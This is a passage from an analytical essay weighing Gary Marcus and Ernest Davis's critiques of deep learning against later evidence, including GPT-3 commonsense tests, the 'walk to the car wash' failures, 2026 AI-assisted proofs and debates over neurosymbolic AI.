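The deepest objection was that Marcus underrated learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, made it in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he concluded that general methods which exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin". He also argued that hand-written knowledge tends to complicate systems in ways that make it harder for them to use more computing power. Danny Lange, who ran AI at the games-software company Unity, told MIT Technology Review in a discussion with Marcus that deep learning was not necessarily a "silver bullet", but that with enough data and the right design, a network can learn abstractions that people cannot interpret.

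Marcus replied that Sutton's successes came from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition. He argued that open-ended tasks were different, citing his tests of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When he gave it a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 answered that there were seventeen frogs. When he wrote that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it answered that they were at his mother's house. Both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but the model had not kept track of the situation. Marcus concluded that a machine needs an internal model of the world that it updates as events happen, and that more data and computing power would not supply one.

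The examples support what Marcus said about GPT-2. Like the Duplex call, however, they are weak evidence about what larger networks could do, which was Sutton's point. Researchers could test Marcus's forecast by building larger networks.

### Causality and the debate in Montreal

Several researchers agreed with Marcus at least in part. Jonathan Mugan tweeted in January 2018 that he loved deep learning but agreed with the paper. He wanted machines that could explain why it only rains outside (a roof blocks the path to the ground). Michael I. Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, said in Steve Lohr's 2018 New York Times article *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?* that trusting "brute force algorithms too much is a faith misplaced".

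Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, went further, arguing, according to Synced, that human-level AI cannot emerge from learning machines that have no model of causes. His argument supports the op-eds' emphasis on causality. In an example from Marcus's paper, taller children know more words, so a program can predict vocabulary from height. But both come from growing up, and a drug that made children taller would not teach them any words. The program cannot learn this from data on height and vocabulary alone.

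Bengio wanted networks to learn causal knowledge for themselves, and was working on ways to infer causes from how data change when circumstances change. Marcus was sympathetic but doubted that this would be enough. They debated for two hours at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, on 23 December 2019. The Batch called the conversation "remarkably civil". Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. Both had been using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and Bengio had given a talk earlier that month on moving deep learning from fast to slow thinking.

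It is less clear how far Marcus and Bengio agreed about symbols. In 2020 Marcus wrote that Bengio had talked during their debate about passing variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages. Marcus took this as a sign that opposition to symbols was easing. In 2022, however, he wrote in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" in the same debate. Both accounts can be true if Bengio thought a neural network could do what the older technique did without a separate system for handling symbols.

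Bengio and Marcus continued the debate in writing. Montreal.AI, which organised the event, lists five replies between 26 December and 1 January on *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, with titles such as "Yoshua's definition of Deep Learning" and "A research program is not a set of techniques". The definition matters because it determines what would count against each side. If deep learning covers any system that learns by adjusting numerical weights, researchers can add reasoning or memory and still call the result deep learning. If it means the standard networks of 2017, Marcus's criticisms are well supported, but we learn little from them about what came next. BigML's *Deep Learning, Part 1* (2019) had already described something similar in Marcus's quarrel with LeCun, who seemed to agree with Marcus "in a way that’s unsatisfying for Marcus".

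In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in Noema that everyone working in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation. They were less convinced by Marcus's remedy, which they described as a hard-coded module for symbols on top of a network. In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, Marcus accused them of walking back decades of history and cited the 2015 review as proof. LeCun has since become a well-known critic of large language models. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus complains that he himself probably made that criticism first, in 2019.

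## How have the claims held up?

OpenAI soon built a larger network that could test Marcus's forecast. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many adjustable weights as GPT-2. Marcus and Davis wanted to try it that August, but OpenAI refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their tests. Each test gave GPT-3 the opening of a small story to continue sensibly. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top.

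In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs, a success rate of 45%. They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game handled well. They also ran most prompts twice, at different settings. The tests show that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes, but not how often it made them in ordinary use. Marcus and Davis's article on the results, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), was less cautious. According to its subtitle, the program "has no idea what it's talking about".

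In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought AI was on a clear path to human-level ability, took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and gave them to a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never deterioration. Also, because GPT-3 chose its words partly at random, even an unchanged model would probably have got some of its old failures right on a second try.

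Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set in June 2022, this time once per prompt. GPT-3 succeeded on 40 of 80, or 50%. That looks like a small improvement, but it could easily be chance. If we treat every run as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 80) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points, and the rates differ by only 5. The true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 18. (The runs weren't really independent, because the same prompts recur, so this is a rough guide.) The retest was too small to show that GPT-3 had improved, and also too small to show that it hadn't.

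The count also doesn't reflect how bad each mistake was. In 2022 GPT-3 answered that the grape juice would spoil the taste but "probably be fine", which Davis and Marcus marked as flawed. They acknowledged that it now gave far fewer bizarre answers, but some of its answers had also got worse. In 2020 it had correctly answered "seven" to the puzzle about frogs on a log that GPT-2 got wrong, but in 2022 it answered five.

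One of the failures closely resembles the question about George Washington's computer. The prompt describes a photograph of Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol together, and states that Klimt died in 1918 and Warhol was born in 1928. GPT-3's answer dated the photograph to 1928 or later, when the correct conclusion was that it was a fake.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI was patching the examples they published. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith found that GPT-3 gave sensible answers to questions it had answered badly in January, and to Marcus and Davis's prompt about the table. He thought OpenAI's contractors were writing the good answers by hand. The company had hired about 40 contractors to produce examples for further training, but a spokesperson denied that anyone edited the answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The June retest supports the denial, because GPT-3 would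 probably not have failed 32 of these 80 examples if OpenAI had been patching published ones.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

Programs did beat one well-known test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as with the pin and the carrot. Davis's *Surveys and commentary* lists a 2023 article, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", which he and Marcus wrote with three colleagues. They did not conclude that the problem of common sense was solved. In January 2025, in a passage that Mind Matters reproduces, they conceded that developers can fix any one example but wrote that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found".

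A good example from early 2026 is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a man called Kevin put this question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and posted the results on the social network Mastodon. All four answered that he should walk. The company Opper AI tested 53 models, and *BrainBench* (2026) reports that most of them gave the same answer. In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave further examples from Gemini and DeepSeek and called the error "salience bias", meaning that the models respond to the short distance stated in the question and overlook the unstated need to bring the car.

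This is the sort of mistake that Marcus and Davis had in mind, but it doesn't show that the models lack the relevant fact. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* began when an interview-coaching system answered "drive", although every chatbot the researchers tried on its own said "walk". The paper attributes such differences to how the prompt is built. The user gets a wrong answer in either case, but if the paper is right, the models had the fact and failed to use it, so giving them another axiom about cars would not help.

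It is hard to say how common such failures are. As *BrainBench* points out, one question can't show how many kinds of mistake a model makes. The question also became famous because chatbots got it wrong, much as Marcus and Davis had kept only the prompts that AI Dungeon failed.

A broader comparison, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), tested reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem before answering. The models were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, and much worse where the two diverge. This can happen with ordinary remarks. For example, a child who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" will assume that they won't be paid if they don't mow it, although the sentence doesn't strictly say so.

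Learned systems now do strict deduction very well, although that was supposed to be the strength of hand-written rules. They do worse at the looser inferences people make in conversation. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the op-eds. Textbook logic would not help with the looser inferences. Davis's kind of rules, which allow for exceptions, might help more, but someone would still have to write them.

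### From a haircut to the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus and Davis's worst misjudgement was to treat booking a haircut as a sign of how far deep learning could go. By 2026 AI could hold conversations "on seemingly any topic", as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* puts it, and was solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that its theorem exactly matched the standard statement, and several independent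 checking programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and found that it depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A month earlier Claude had found a result with less help. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting *n* variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. There were faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis this is true of every possible method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens (words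 or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

Few people had expected this so soon. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

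Davis and Marcus also revised their view of AI and mathematics as new results appeared. In April 2025 they published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". In July they called the Olympiad scores "impressive accomplishments" in "DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?", but found it much harder to say how much the scores mattered for the field.

So Marcus and Davis drew the wrong conclusion from Duplex about the limits of deep learning. It would be unfair to blame them for not foreseeing the Riemann proof, since hardly anyone did. But they had advised the field to reconsider its strategy, and if researchers had largely abandoned deep learning in 2018, they would not have built these systems.

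### Can people rely on the answers?

The claim about reliability has held up better. The models tested in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* were nearly perfect at one kind of inference and much worse at another, so a user who has seen them do something difficult can't assume they will get something easy right.

It also matters how often a model declines a question instead of answering it wrongly. Suppose that two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines the others, its rate of wrong answers on those 40 is 60%. If the second answers only two of them wrongly, its rate is 5%, and a user who couldn't check the answers would be far safer with it. A low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer more questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

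The uneven results support Marcus and Davis, because people can't simply trust a system that is excellent at logic and unreliable about errands. But the results don't show that they were right about the remedy. The two models in the example could have the same grasp of time, space and causality and differ only in what their developers rewarded. If developers can train a model to admit ignorance, they can make it safer to rely on without the redesign the op-ed demanded.

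The prediction about fake news is harder to judge. Zuckerberg's timeline of five to ten years, given in 2018, runs until 2028. In 2019, MIT researchers' models could recognise machine-written text but not falsehood, partly because they lacked knowledge about the world. Today's models contain vastly more such knowledge. They can also compare dates and follow an argument, as they would need to do to catch the op-ed's misleading article. But a fact-checking program that guesses will sometimes invent evidence against a true story. And no program can verify a news story the way Lean verifies a proof, because the facts may be disputed or not yet reported.

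### How much of the credit belongs to symbols?

Marcus thinks the successes of 2026 support him. He makes this argument without Davis. Davis's lists of his own writings include May 2025 comments on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the July 2025 Olympiad piece, but nothing on the 2026 proofs.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but listed reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. They had relied on Lean, which is symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built. Medicine, biology and business have nothing like it. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat of brute force that led to little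 else. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge said the next day that this number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

Marcus is right about the human guidance in this case. Alpöge wrote that he had led Claude to the right setting before "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the 3-SAT algorithm needed no such guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also cites Quanta Magazine's observation that most of the more than 370 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

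The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, though it sometimes gets questions about car washes wrong.

Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, and one of his opponents shares it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". The two roughly agree that the methods work best where results can be tested, but they disagree about how much that covers. Marcus is thinking of medicine and business, where answers are hard to verify, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where a developer can measure whether a new model is better than the last one.

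This distinction also differs from the one Marcus and Davis drew in 2018 between closed and open domains. Nobody could have covered the steps of an unknown proof in advance, but mathematics turned out to be feasible for AI because a machine can check the answers, however many possibilities there are.

It is less clear that Lean deserves credit for finding the proofs. A checker flags wrong steps so that a model can try again, but Lean doesn't come up with the steps. Without a checker, nobody would trust 17 million lines from a program that makes mistakes. At the Olympiad, DeepMind's 2024 system needed people to translate the problems first and took up to three days over some of them. As Willison points out, its 2025 system reached gold with a single model, within the time limit and without that translation. In July 2026, Alpöge used Anthropic's Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian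 conjecture, an old problem in algebra. He could announce it in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a tiny social media post, and mathematicians could check it by ordinary calculation.

Even where Lean is essential, it is a tool that a learned model uses, as an accountant uses a calculator, rather than innate knowledge. In the 2019 op-ed, Marcus and Davis called for machines that grasp time, space and causality from the moment of their assembly, and Lean supplies none of these. It has rules of logic, and mathlib adds algebra and number theory, but neither contains anything about cups, beetles or what happens to a hand under boiling water. The proofs therefore support Marcus's older view that networks work better together with symbols, but not the claim that machines need innate common sense, since Claude reached this level without it.

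Mathlib vindicates knowledge engineering to some extent. It is a huge body of knowledge that people wrote down as explicit statements, and it has proved extremely useful. But the Riemann proof also changes how much human labor such work requires. Davis and colleagues needed three person-months for their small theory of containers. Claude and Alpöge produced eight times as many lines as all of mathlib, though most were unnecessary, since a 76,000-line version appeared within five days and also passed Rubinstein's checks. If learned models can write formal knowledge in bulk, they might one day write the commonsense theories that people never finished, but nothing like Lean exists to catch mistakes about common sense.

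Marcus makes a broader claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which lets a language model read and edit files and run commands. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to a component in its leaked source code, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, built from the kind of IF-THEN rules that the founders of AI would have recognised. In a post on X in May 2026, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and called Claude Code's success "complete vindication".

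Nearly all software contains IF-THEN rules. If they make a system neurosymbolic, then Duplex was neurosymbolic too, since ordinary code connected its network to the telephone and to the human operators. In that case, the first op-ed used the wrong example. The tools clearly help, but so does a language model that can use them well. Showing that the symbolic part explains the success would require running the same code with a weaker model, and the same model with much simpler code, to see which change hurt performance more. Marcus reported no such comparison.

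Marcus has better evidence from a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that their hybrid planning system used nearly a hundred times less energy than the language-model approach they compared it with. He also notes that they built it for one purpose, and that a general system would have to determine what each task requires.

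In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that such combinations are the most promising route to capable and trustworthy AI, and reject the claim that "scaling is all you need". They describe their field as a "broad church", and it now includes Claude Code, AlphaGo and a theorem prover. Because the field is defined so broadly, Marcus can easily claim these systems' successes, and it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.
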